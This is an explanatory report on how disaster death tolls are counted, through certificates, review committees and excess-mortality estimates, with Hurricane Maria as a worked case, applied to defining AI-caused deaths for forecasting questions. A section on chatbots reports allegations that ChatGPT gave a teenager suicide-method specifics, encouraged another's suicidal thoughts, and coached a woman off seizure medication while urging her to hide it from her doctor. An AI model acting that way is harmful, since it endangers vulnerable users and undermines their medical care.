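# Counting Deaths Caused by AI: Lessons from Excess Mortality and Disaster Death Tolls

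## What a death toll counts

A death toll is the number of people an event killed. After a plane crash, investigators can usually determine it by matching bodies to a passenger list. There is no such list for a pandemic, a heat wave or a hurricane, so the toll depends heavily on the method of counting. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the official count was 64 deaths, while one survey-based estimate was 4,645. *Assessing Morbidity and Mortality Associated with the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Stoto and Wynia, 2020) treats this gap as an extreme example of a common problem.

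Anyone counting the deaths from an AI disaster will face the same problem. Forecasters and survey researchers often define an AI catastrophe by a number of deaths. In the MIT survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

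Those percentages also cover large enough financial losses, so they are not forecasts of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal paths to the threshold. For deaths, one expert might have counted only people a weapon killed outright, while another might have included everyone who died in the disorder afterward. The threshold also matters. An earlier forecasting tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, and its participants gave far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

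A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for eventually answering it yes or no. These need to specify which deaths count, over what period, and whose figure is final. Disaster researchers have not agreed on how to settle these points. The broadest attempt to do so is the National Academies' *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020), written by an expert committee. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored the work, in large part because the Maria figures disagreed so badly. The committee found that no uniform framework was in wide use and that no single federal body in the United States oversees the counting of disaster deaths, which falls mostly to states, territories and counties.

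### Counts and estimates

The committee sorts the methods into two families, individual counts and population estimates. In an individual count, a doctor, coroner or medical examiner decides whether the event was a cause of each death, and a central office adds up the cases. Coroners and medical examiners investigate sudden and unnatural deaths. In a population estimate, researchers use statistics to infer the toll for a whole population, without identifying the people who died of the event. They may interview a sample of households about recent deaths and scale up the answers, or compare all the deaths in a place with the number that would normally have occurred there.

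New York City's health department published figures from both families for the first wave of COVID-19. Stoto and Wynia report that the city recorded 32,107 deaths from all causes between March 11 and May 2, 2020, and that the department estimated 24,172 of them were above the normal level for the season. Laboratory tests had confirmed the virus in 13,831 people who died, and death certificates named it for another 5,048 who had no positive test. Neither tests nor certificates had linked the remaining 5,293 deaths, 22% of the estimated total, to COVID-19. These may include people with undiagnosed infections and people who died of something else because they stayed away from hospitals, but the estimate cannot separate the two groups.

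Individual counts tend to be low because an official needs evidence to put a death on the list, and the evidence is weakest when the event killed someone through an ordinary disease. If a man with a bad heart dies during an evacuation, his death looks much like the heart deaths that happen every week. The January 2025 fires in Los Angeles directly killed 31 civilians, while researchers estimated 440 excess deaths from smoke, difficulty reaching healthcare and other secondary effects, according to *Wildfire smoke-related PM2.5 concentration measurements, perceived indoor air quality, and health symptoms*.

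Population estimates can also sometimes be badly wrong. In 2006 Burnham and colleagues surveyed households in Iraq and estimated that the war had caused 654,965 excess deaths. A polling firm, Opinion Research Business, later estimated 1.2 million, then revised the number to 1 million. Both surveys' estimates were much larger than those from other sources. Critics attacked the methods of both surveys, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured the lead investigator of the Burnham study. The National Academies committee concludes from this that a simple before-and-after comparison of death rates from household interviews is not enough.

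The committee regards a death count as a kind of estimate. In its view, counts and statistical estimates are both incomplete ways to gauge a total that nobody can observe, and both change with time and method. A count looks more precise only because officials publish it to the last digit with no margin of error. In May 2020, Colorado's disease surveillance records held 1,150 COVID-19 deaths, but only 878 of the death certificates mentioned the disease. Stoto and Wynia note that using the certificates instead cut the toll by 24%, though the facts about the patients had not changed.

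The committee does not think that either counts or estimates are always better. Counts are available sooner and show who died and how, which officials need to know to pay death benefits or prevent similar deaths. Estimates usually take longer and depend on modeling assumptions, but they include deaths that no certifier would have connected to the event. This makes estimates better for finding the total number of deaths in a large disaster, and Stoto and Wynia say that the statistical figures for Hurricane Maria are much more accurate than the count of 64. Estimates lose this advantage when the toll is small, as the arithmetic of excess deaths below shows.

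When a disaster has several defensible death tolls, interested parties can pick the one that suits them. The National Academies committee warns that expecting a single toll for each disaster leaves mortality figures open to manipulation and confusion. Comparing figures produced by different methods can also mislead. For example, counts of COVID-19 deaths run low, while survey estimates of infections run higher than the number of diagnosed cases, so dividing the first by the second makes the disease look less lethal than it is. Comparing an individual count of deaths from one disaster with a population estimate for another would be similarly misleading.

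### Direct, indirect and partially attributable deaths

Anyone making an individual count must decide how close the connection between a death and the event has to be. The National Academies committee proposes three classes:

- A direct death comes from the physical force of the event or an immediate consequence of it. A person whom flying debris kills in a hurricane is a direct death.
- An indirect death comes from unsafe conditions or lost services around the event. A kidney patient who dies because the storm has closed the dialysis center is an indirect death.
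- A partially attributable death is one that nobody can definitively tie to the event, but to which the event more likely than not contributed. The committee's examples include the suicide, during or after a disaster, of a person who already had a mental illness.

A direct death can come long after the disaster. If someone suffers a head injury in a building collapse, falls into a coma and dies many years later, the committee would still classify the death as direct.

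For indirect deaths the committee applies a but-for test, under which the death would not have occurred but for the conditions that the disaster created. The line between indirect and partially attributable deaths is harder to draw. In one place the committee asks only that the disaster probably played a contributing role in a partially attributable death, while in another it describes a death that would have been unlikely but for the disaster. A death that the disaster contributed to but that would have happened anyway meets only the first of these standards. The committee calls the partially attributable category "intentionally nebulous" and expects officials to move deaths from it into the indirect class as evidence accumulates.

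That flexibility suits public health work, where losing information would be worse than classifying it loosely, but it is awkward for a question with a numerical threshold. A toll of direct deaths alone can fall below the threshold while a toll of all three classes exceeds it, and reclassifying a death can add it to the count or remove it after the deadline. A population estimate avoids the sorting by counting all three classes together, but nobody can then recover a figure for direct deaths from it.

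### Expected and excess deaths

The most common population estimate rests on one subtraction. Expected deaths, also called the baseline, are the deaths that would have occurred in a place and period without the event. Nobody can observe this number, so researchers estimate it from other data, typically deaths in the same place in earlier years. Excess deaths are observed deaths minus expected deaths. Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which sets out the method behind the World Health Organization's pandemic figures, write it for each country *c* and month *t* as

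δ(c,t) = Y(c,t) − E(c,t)

where Y is the number of deaths from all causes, E is the expected number and δ is the excess.

Researchers can do the same for a single cause of death. The following figures for the Mexican state of Sonora come from *Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sonora, Mexico, 2015–2022*:

| Cause of death | Expected | Observed | Excess (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
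| Cardiovascular disease | 14,103 | 15,637 | 1,534 (1,006 to 2,061) |
| Stroke and related disease (part of the row above) | 1,964 | 1,976 | 12 (−110 to 134) |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 12,528 | 12,528 |

The subtraction in the top row is 15,637 − 14,103 = 1,534. The numbers in brackets are a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at that level, given the model's assumptions. The interval comes from uncertainty about the baseline. The expected number of cardiovascular deaths could plausibly have been as low as 13,576 or as high as 14,631, and subtracting these from 15,637 gives 2,061 and 1,006.

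A confidence interval therefore doesn't reflect every source of error. This calculation treats observed deaths as a fixed number, so unregistered deaths don't widen the interval, and a poor choice of model may not widen it either. When a question's threshold falls inside the interval, the resolution criteria have to state whether the central estimate or the interval determines the answer. For example, if a question had asked whether Sonora had more than 2,000 excess cardiovascular deaths, the answer based on the central estimate would be no, but the interval would also include totals above 2,000.

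The row for stroke shows how excess mortality can miss a small toll. The best estimate is 12 excess deaths, but the data are compatible with an increase of more than 100 deaths or a decrease of similar size. An event could have caused 100 stroke deaths in Sonora in this period without the subtraction revealing it. Counting deaths individually might have identified some of them.

COVID-19, by contrast, was a new disease, so the expected number of deaths from it was zero and the excess is the number recorded. When a cause has no history, subtracting the expected deaths doesn't change the count, so the result is only as accurate as the recording of that cause.

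A clear excess does not prove what caused it. Researchers infer that the event was responsible because deaths rose after it, but according to the National Academies committee, they imply this causal link without demonstrating it. If a bad influenza season began in the same month, the excess would include influenza deaths too. The inference is only as strong as the effort to rule out such explanations, for example by adjusting for the season and for people moving away, and by testing whether a different baseline changes the result.

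### The counting window

Both kinds of method need a counting window, the period after an event within which deaths count toward the toll. The National Academies committee notes that in excess-death studies a short window leaves out people who die of the event later, but the longer the window, the less believable the baseline becomes as a projection of what would have happened without the event.

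The second problem grows quickly as the counting period gets longer. Suppose that 1,000 people normally die each month in a region, and that an event kills 200 more within four weeks. Over one month, 1,200 deaths are observed, and the excess is clear even if the baseline is wrong by 2%, or 20 deaths. Over a year, the expected number is 12,000, and the same 2% error is 240 deaths, which is more than the event caused, so the event's toll can no longer be distinguished from an error in the baseline.

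This drift does not affect individual counts, because an official can trace a particular death to an injury however old it is. But individual counts are never finished. According to the National Academies committee, the total for a major disaster can keep changing for years, and there is too little research to set even a minimum period for tracking deaths. Any cutoff in a forecasting question is therefore a convention, and the question's author should state it in advance, along with the date by which the chosen figure must be published.

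### A net figure

Excess deaths are a net figure, because the number of observed deaths reflects everything that happened in the period, including deaths that the event prevented. For the pandemic, Knutson and colleagues treat the observed total as the sum of expected deaths, deaths from the virus, and indirect deaths from its effects on health systems and society, minus deaths averted. In countries where COVID-19 spread little, whether because of lockdowns or for other reasons, fewer people died from traffic accidents, air pollution or influenza-like illness, and the excess could be negative even if the virus killed some people there.

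In a count of excess deaths, lives saved offset lives lost. If an event kills 300 people and prevents 200 other deaths, the excess is 100. This measures how many more people died than would have without the event, which in this case is 200 fewer than the event killed. The difference could be large for an AI system that hospitals use widely, if it prevented some deaths and caused others. Anyone who writes a question about excess deaths is therefore asking for a net figure, even if they don't realize it.

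### Three difficulties with AI deaths

An AI system will seldom kill people as directly as debris does in a disaster, and the deaths it might cause are hard to count for three reasons.

They may be indirect: an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a hospital network, and patients die because the staff cannot treat them in time.

They may be delayed: patients miss scans or treatment during the shutdown and die months later of diseases they already had.

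Deaths linked to AI may also have causes spread across a person's life. A chatbot, for example, is one influence among several on a suicide, perhaps alongside an illness, a loss or an earlier attempt.

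## Counting deaths one at a time: certificates, coroners and review panels

In the United States, individual counts of disaster deaths draw mainly on death certificates, where the certifier records any link to the disaster.

### From the certifier to the official toll

A US death certificate has two parts for medical causes. In Part I the certifier writes a chain of conditions, one to a line, with the most recent at the top and the one that started the chain, called the underlying cause, at the bottom. Official tables of causes of death generally use the underlying cause. Part II is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of the chain. A separate box, "Describe how injury occurred", is for the circumstances of an injury. The certifier also gives a manner of death. According to the National Academies committee, most states offer five options: natural, accidental, suicide,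 homicide and undetermined.

Suppose a hurricane floods the roads, and a woman with kidney failure dies because she can't get to dialysis. Part I of her death certificate might list too much potassium in the blood, caused by end-stage kidney disease, and the manner of death would probably be natural. Those entries leave out the hurricane, so the certifier has to add it. *Death Certification Fact Sheets* (2026), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, includes a sample certificate that does so in Part II: "Unable to receive dialysis due to flooded roads following Hurricane Ian."

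The CDC's *A Reference Guide for Certification of Deaths* (2017) sets out the procedure for deaths that may be related to a disaster. The certifier first checks whether a disaster has occurred, using sources such as official weather warnings and emergency declarations, then decides from the evidence whether it led to the death, directly or indirectly. If so, the certifier writes the type and name of the disaster on the certificate.

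For the middle step, the CDC gives two tests, one stricter than the other. Its one-page summary suggests a but-for test, which is whether the person would have died "when he/she did" without the disaster. Elsewhere, the CDC tells certifiers to report the disaster if they think it played any role in the death. If a man with severe heart disease dies the night after a storm, his death might easily meet the second test but not the first, so two careful certifiers could follow the same guide and disagree about him. Because the first test includes the words "when he/she did", a death that the disaster brought forward by a week counts in full.

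An indirect death can be missed at several points in this process. In a few jurisdictions, coroners and medical examiners may not investigate such natural deaths, and the doctor who signs the certificate may never ask about the storm. Certifiers who do ask may not know that indirect deaths count. The CDC gives this as one reason for the undercounts that reviewers found after Hurricane Ike in 2008 and the tornadoes of April 2011. Even a certifier who accepts the connection may leave the storm's name off the certificate.

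Coding then removes more information. Statisticians translate certificates into the International Classification of Diseases, a standard list of codes. The list includes a code for victims of a cataclysmic storm, but no code marks an event as a disaster. To count a disaster's deaths, researchers therefore have to search the certificates' free text, which misses any death whose certificate doesn't name the disaster. Puerto Rico's official count of 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria was an individual count, so it could have missed deaths in this way.

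The procedure can cover technological events. The CDC's flow chart *Determining and Completing Certificates for Disaster-Related Deaths* (2024) includes human-induced hazards, such as industrial explosions and bombings. A cyberattack serious enough for a governor to declare an emergency could plausibly qualify. For a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the certifier would stop at the first step because no authority would have declared a disaster.

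Investigators might also trace a disaster to an AI system only months afterward. The CDC's handling of terrorism deaths offers a precedent, since certifiers can amend a completed death certificate if the federal government later designates the attack as terrorism. Certifiers could do the same for an AI disaster, but someone would have to go back to every certificate.

### What the circumstances of death add

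Hurricane Irma struck Florida in September 2017. *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* (Issa, Ramadugu and colleagues, 2018) reports 129 confirmed deaths in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina between September 4 and October 10. Only 11 were direct. Seven people drowned in floods, and four died of injuries from trees. The paper classifies 115 deaths as indirect and the other three, which included a homicide and a suicide, as possibly related.

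CDC staff collected media reports of deaths and asked the states to confirm them. Florida, where 123 of the 129 people died, also searched the text of the cause-of-death and injury fields in its electronic death records. This search misses a death if the certifier did not mention the storm.

Issa and colleagues sorted the deaths by circumstance because medical causes give too little information about what went wrong. Blunt force trauma, for instance, could result from a car crash or a falling branch. They found that power outages had contributed to 47 deaths, more than a third of the total, although "power outage" is not a medical cause of death. Sixteen of these people died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Another 17 died of heat without air conditioning, including 14 residents of a single assisted-living facility that had no power for several days. Three more depended on electrically powered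 treatment such as supplemental oxygen.

A hospital computer outage would likewise be a circumstance, so a count of the deaths it caused would depend on what certifiers wrote in the free text. Officials could help by giving the incident a single name early, which certifiers could use and researchers could search for.

Circumstances can also overlap. In the Irma data, 46 people died when an existing illness got worse and 47 died in connection with a power outage, but 20 people belong to both groups. Adding the two tallies would give 93 deaths, but the groups contain only 73 people. Combining separate lists of deaths from "AI failure" and "hospital understaffing" could also count some deaths twice.

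The total of 129 may be too low. Issa and colleagues point out that surveillance ended on a fixed date, which can exclude indirect deaths that officials report late, and that their count omitted changes certifiers made after registering a death.

### Japan's certification committees

In Japan a local committee decides whether a death was disaster-related, normally only after the family applies. *Disaster-related deaths* (Yamamura, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea behind this system to a flood in August 1967, after which officials wanted to pay relief to the victims' relatives. The law on condolence payments defines a disaster-related death as one from injuries that got worse after the disaster, or from illness brought on by the physical strain of evacuation. Most of these are indirect deaths in this report's terms.

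*Examining the Indirect Death Surveillance System of The Great East Japan Earthquake* (Zheng, Feng and Ishiwatari, 2022) describes the procedure. A relative or other representative of the dead person submits documents to the local government. A committee of doctors, lawyers, officials and other professionals then reviews the case. If the committee accepts it, the family receives 5 million yen when the dead person was its main earner and 2.5 million yen otherwise. The national government pays half of this, and the prefecture and the municipality pay a quarter each.

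The best-studied committee is in Minamisoma, a city near the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The tsunami of March 11, 2011 killed 636 people there. By early 2022 the committee had certified another 520 deaths as disaster-related. Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Disaster-Related Deaths Among Hemodialysis Patients*, searched the committee's records for people who were on dialysis at the time or started it because of evacuation, and found 13. These patients died between 10 and 1,601 days after the disaster.

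Some of these histories show a clear mechanism. An 80-year-old man on dialysis three times a week could not continue it after he was evacuated. His treatment stopped six days after the disaster, his kidney disease worsened, and he died on day 23. This sequence of events, which no population estimate could supply, is strong evidence that the evacuation killed him.

The latest of the 13 deaths is much harder to judge. A 72-year-old woman struggled to find a hospital that could give her dialysis three times a week. She developed dementia within a year, doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia, and she died of kidney disease more than four years after the disaster. The evacuation may well have shortened her life, but she already had kidney failure, heart failure and diseased arteries. The committee had to answer yes or no, even though her file cannot show how long she would have lived if she had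 stayed at home.

Yoshida and colleagues report that Japan has no unified national guidelines for these decisions and that the public can learn little about the criteria committees use. One published standard, the Nagaoka criteria, dates from a 2004 earthquake and covers deaths within six months of a disaster. In Minamisoma, according to Yamamura and colleagues, 37.8% of the 520 disaster-related deaths occurred later than that, so a strict six-month limit would have excluded nearly 200 of them.

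The ratio of indirect to direct deaths therefore depends heavily on the date of the count. On February 5, 2024, the toll from the January 1 Noto earthquake stood at 240, including 15 reported indirect deaths, or about one for every 15 direct deaths. Yamamura and colleagues also cite a figure of 30 disaster-related deaths, whose causes officials had not disclosed. Both numbers were provisional, because indirect deaths can occur months after a disaster. In Minamisoma, 59% of the certified deaths occurred more than three months after the 2011 disaster. Across Fukushima Prefecture, indirect deaths eventually far outnumbered direct ones.

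### How much depends on the committee

A committee can miss deaths because nobody applies. Yamamura and colleagues give the example of an older person who lived alone and left no relatives. Some families find the paperwork too burdensome. When someone dies years after a disaster, the hospital may already have discarded the medical records.

Zheng and colleagues tried to measure the error for the 2011 disaster. They estimated each municipality's excess deaths from 2011 to 2017, subtracted the known direct deaths, and treated the remainder as indirect deaths.

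| Prefecture | Reported indirect deaths | Estimated indirect deaths | Estimated minus reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miyagi | 925 | 1,734 | 809 |
| Iwate | 467 | 1,350 | 883 |
| Fukushima | 2,229 | 1,573 | −656 |

They estimate a total of 4,657 indirect deaths in the three prefectures, against an official figure of 3,784 for the disaster, and conclude that the system undercounts. But the errors varied by prefecture, and committees appear to have missed almost two-thirds of the indirect deaths in Iwate while certifying too many in Fukushima.

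However, the estimate is too uncertain to show that any particular committee was wrong. In a preliminary calculation for 2010 to 2019, Zheng and colleagues put expected deaths at 624,695. A 1% error in that number would be more than 6,000 deaths, which is more than the entire official count of indirect deaths. The same calculation gave 6,988 indirect deaths, about 50% more than their final model. Excess deaths are also a net figure, so Fukushima's committees could have been right about every death they certified if other deaths fell over the same years.

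The payments could bias the count in either direction. Families have a reason to apply, and committee members may not want to refuse a grieving household. But the municipality that organizes the committee pays a quarter of each award, which gives it a reason to reject claims. Tying a count of AI deaths to compensation would create similar pressures, with the added problem that a company might be paying.

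Defenders of review panels can reply that much of this variation is avoidable. Yamamura and colleagues want unified criteria based on medical evidence, an easier application process and a shared database. Two reviewers could also judge each file independently, with a third settling disagreements. The panel could then publish how often the first two disagreed, which would give a rough measure of uncertainty that case-by-case counts usually lack.

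These proposals are sensible, but Yamamura and colleagues do not measure how much variation common criteria would remove. Publishing criteria also does not ensure that people use them. The standards applied by Minamisoma's committee became public in 2024, and many experts and committee members elsewhere did not yet know of them. Committees can also agree and still be wrong, since every committee in Japan could have applied the six-month limit identically and missed the same late deaths. Double review would not catch a death that no family submitted, so a panel meant to settle a forecasting question would need a way to find cases without waiting for applications.

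### The patient death after the Synnovis attack

The nearest technological equivalent to a missed dialysis session is the care that London hospitals postponed after a ransomware attack in June 2024. In such attacks, criminals lock up an organization's data and demand payment. This one disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other pathology services for hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*.

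One of them, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, confirmed a year later that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust's patient safety investigation had identified "a number of contributing factors that led to the patient's death", according to a *Health Service Journal* story reposted by Patient Safety Learning (2025). One was a long wait for a blood test result, which the trust attributed to the attack. Synnovis's chief executive, Mark Dollar, also used the phrase "one of the contributing factors", Pharmacy Business reported in *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack*.

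The hospital's own investigators made the finding. As the trust's statement reports it, they did not conclude that the patient would have survived but for the late result. The trust did not name the other factors, so outsiders cannot work this out themselves. Based on the published wording, the death fits the partially attributable class better than the indirect one.

Some of this caution disappeared in the news coverage. The Independent printed the trust's statement but introduced it by reporting that the patient died "as a result of" the long wait. A forecasting question that accepted "credible media reports" could be resolved on a stronger causal claim than the investigators had made.

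A question about deaths from the attack with a deadline at the end of 2024 would have closed six months before the trust's announcement. One confirmed death is also a poor guide to the total when thousands of patients had their care postponed, which is why other researchers study ransomware statistically. The trust's statement does not suggest that AI was involved, but investigators would have had the same evidence about the patient if an AI-assisted attack had hit the same laboratories.

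### Chatbots in coroners' and civil courts

By late 2026, relatives had filed dozens of lawsuits blaming chatbots for deaths, and at least one English coroner had discussed a chatbot at an inquest, the public hearing into how someone died. In three prominent cases, the published accounts include a coroner's concerns and families' allegations, but no finding by a coroner or court that the chatbot contributed to the death.

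In the English case, Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died by suicide after asking ChatGPT about methods. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, told the inquest that Walker had been "asking for specifics" and that ChatGPT had shown some concern, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation", according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), which quotes a report in the *Guardian*. Wilkinson said he was worried about the effects of AI software but felt unable to act because its scope was growing. He did not say in these remarks that Walker would have lived without ChatGPT, or that its answers contributed to his death.

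The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an online monitor that collects news about AI incidents, and it contains a much stronger statement about the same death. According to the summary in its entry *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), the system's failure to block harmful information "directly contributed to his death", and the explanation beneath it refers to "a causal link". An AI system generated both passages, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official views. Whether this death counts toward a threshold could therefore depend on whether the question accepts the monitor or requires a coroner's conclusion.

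Even a coroner's report about a chatbot might not establish that the chatbot contributed to the death. Coroners in England and Wales must write a "prevention of future deaths" report when an investigation reveals a risk that they believe someone should act on. *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2022) explains that the risk need not have contributed to the death under investigation. A count of the reports that mention chatbots would therefore be a count of coroners' concerns, and could include deaths that had entirely different causes.

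In the United States the claims have come mainly through civil lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replied in a court filing that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both accounts come from parties to the case, and if they settle, the court may never rule on causation.

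The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that 30 of the suits against OpenAI concerned one school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Some of the others allege harm to consumers but no death.

The third case shows how a chatbot can be missing from the medical record even when its alleged role is specific. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, was found dead in her Seattle apartment on February 14, 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT coached her to come off her seizure medication rapidly and encouraged her to hide this from her doctor (Cara, 2026, *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*). The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) gives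 the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A certifier could add in Part II that she had been reducing her medication. To connect the death to ChatGPT, the certifier would also have to learn where she got the advice and think it worth recording.

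## Hurricane Maria: one storm counted in three ways

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and cut off electricity, running water and telephones. The government's count of certified deaths was 64, while a Harvard-led household survey estimated 4,645 deaths. Researchers also estimated excess deaths from Puerto Rico's death registry, and most of these estimates fell between 900 and 3,000. The government eventually adopted one of them, 2,975, as the official toll.

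### From 64 to 2,975

The official count lost credibility within weeks. On October 4 it jumped from 16 to 34, and the public suspected political manipulation, according to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a study the government later commissioned. Such jumps are common after disasters because recording nearly stops at first and then catches up, but officials did not explain this. On November 8 the secretary of public safety said the government would announce only deaths that doctors certified. By early December the count had reached 64, where it stayed until the following August.

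Meanwhile, journalists and academics had used early registry figures to estimate more than 1,000 excess deaths in September and October alone. In December the government stopped sharing its mortality data. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, who ran the Harvard survey (*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, 2018), asked for the data, but the government refused. In February 2018, after months of public pressure, Governor Ricardo Rosselló commissioned the George Washington University study (WHYY, *Hurricane Maria caused 2,975 deaths In Puerto Rico, independent study estimates*).

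The Harvard survey appeared on May 29. In June a judge ordered the registry to release its death counts, which researchers and journalists had been unable to obtain, according to *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria* (Rivera and Rolke, 2019). The government also issued an interim estimate of 1,427 but didn't give the details needed to assess it (Spagat and van Weezel, *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, 2020). On August 28 George Washington University published its estimate, and the governor raised the official toll from 64 to 2,975 (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

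The death toll remained in dispute after the new figure came out. Demonstrators had already put 4,645 on T-shirts, hats and placards, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article arguing for a lower toll of about 1,100.

### Why certificates missed so many deaths

In Puerto Rico, the Institute of Forensic Sciences has to confirm every disaster-related death. Kishore and colleagues explain that someone must bring the body to San Juan, the capital, or have a medical examiner travel to the town where the person died. After Maria, many roads were impassable and telephones didn't work. Rivera and Rolke cite reports that the morgues filled and that hundreds of bodies were cremated without a proper examination.

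The way doctors filled out death certificates was a second obstacle. George Washington University interviewed 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths, and found that most physicians had no formal training in certifying them. Several who saw the CDC's disaster guidance thought the section for contributing conditions was meant for more medical detail. Others were reluctant to attribute deaths to the hurricane because the judgment seemed subjective and they worried about liability.

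The study also concludes that, under the official conventions, only direct deaths were counted. But Rivera and Rolke say the toll of 64 included indirect deaths. If they are right, it included very few.

The deaths were registered, but registration took 17 days on average, up from 12 the year before, partly because offices without power had to work on paper. Registry staff noticed that daily deaths were well above the usual 75 or so, checked the certificates, and found that hardly any mentioned the storm. Officials therefore could not tell from the records which deaths the storm had caused.

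### Rebuilding the Harvard estimate

Without the registry data, Kishore and colleagues had to collect their own. In January and February 2018 their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households out of about 1.14 million on the island. One adult in each household listed everyone who had lived there in 2017, including anyone who had died. Of the 9,522 people listed, 18 had died before the hurricane and 38 had died between September 20 and December 31.

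The first step was to turn the 38 deaths into an annual rate. Subtracting the 18 people who had already died leaves 9,504, and the researchers used a counting window of 102 days:

38 ÷ (9,504 × 102/365) = 0.0143, or 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year

Next, they compared this with the official death rate for the same months of 2016. They report a rise of 62%, which implies a 2016 rate of about 8.8 per 1,000 and a difference of about 5.5. The last step was to apply that difference to the whole population for 102 days:

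5.5 per 1,000 × 3.03 million × 102/365 ≈ 4,660

Without the rounding, the result is 4,645.

The population figure of 3.03 million came from the survey. The article's methods section describes using the official 2016 population, about 3.41 million, but the published results fit only the smaller number. With 3.03 million, the confidence interval formula gives a margin of 3,852 deaths, which reproduces the published range of 793 to 8,498. With 3.41 million, the margin would be about 4,330 and the central estimate about 5,200.

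The interval is so wide because the survey found only 38 deaths. At the 2016 death rate, about 23 people in the sample would have died in those 102 days anyway, so the estimate rests on about 15 additional deaths, each representing about 319 on the island. Another random sample could easily have contained several more or fewer deaths. For a count of 38, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √38, or about 12, so the data are compatible with 26 to 50 deaths in the sample, which corresponds to an excess of about 800 to 8,500 on the island.

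Researchers could later check the survey against registry data. George Washington University counted 11,375 deaths from September through December 2017. *So, how many did die due to Maria?* (Rolke, 2020) puts the deaths from September 1 to 19, before the storm, at 1,582. That leaves about 9,800 after landfall, while the survey's death rate implies about 12,100. A sample that matched the registry would have contained about 31 deaths, seven fewer than the survey recorded. Those seven deaths added roughly 2,300 to the estimated toll.

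Spagat and van Weezel are too harsh when they say that the width of the interval makes the survey "almost meaningless". Even the bottom of the interval was 12 times the official count, and the survey established this while the government was withholding its data. It also collected information that a registry does not hold. Families attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care, and the average household went 84 days without electricity.

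However, the survey could not give a precise toll and was not designed to. Kishore and colleagues chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in mortality. Halving the width of the interval would have taken about four times as many households. The demonstrators left the range off their placards, but when the press asked whether 4,645 people had died, the researchers replied in Harvard University's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) that the number was in the middle of a range.

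### Households with nobody left to ask

Household surveys are subject to survivor bias because a household can report a death only if someone in it survives. When a person who lived alone died, the Harvard interviewers had nobody to talk to, so the survey recorded no deaths in one-person households, even though people who live alone are often old.

Kishore and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people living alone had died at the same rate as in 2016, a cautious assumption because it gives them no additional deaths from the storm. They also adjusted for household size, because large households were overrepresented in the sample. These changes raised the estimate to 5,740, with an interval of 1,506 to 9,889.

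The correction was reasonable, but it moved the estimate further from what the registry later showed. Survivor bias had made the survey's figure too low, while chance had probably made it too high by a larger amount. Researchers can correct a bias if they know its direction, but they usually can't tell whether chance has made a single sample's estimate too high or too low.

### The registry estimates

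Registry studies avoid sampling error of this kind because they start from all recorded deaths. Their main difficulty is the expected number.

Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018), in *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, calculated the toll through December 2017. They found 1,139 excess deaths, according to Puerto Rico Report's *Excess Deaths in Puerto Rico*, and considered this conservative because they had not allowed for the island's shrinking population. Spagat and van Weezel explain that Santos-Lozada and Howard also subtracted the upper limit of the expected range from the observed deaths, where other researchers subtract the central value. Their figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

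Spagat and van Weezel used the central value to estimate 910 excess deaths in September and October, with an interval of about 440 to 1,400. They also tested whether their model would find an excess when there was no hurricane. In seven of the eight months before September 2017, deaths fell within the predicted range. Deaths in January exceeded it by about 70, which they treated as a small warning that the method may overestimate excess deaths. The prediction error for September and October was about 4.5 times as large in 2017 as in the earlier years, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

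Extending the window to December barely changed the central estimate, which was 920, but widened the interval to between −40 and 1,870. There was little sign of additional deaths in November and December, and including those months mostly added noise.

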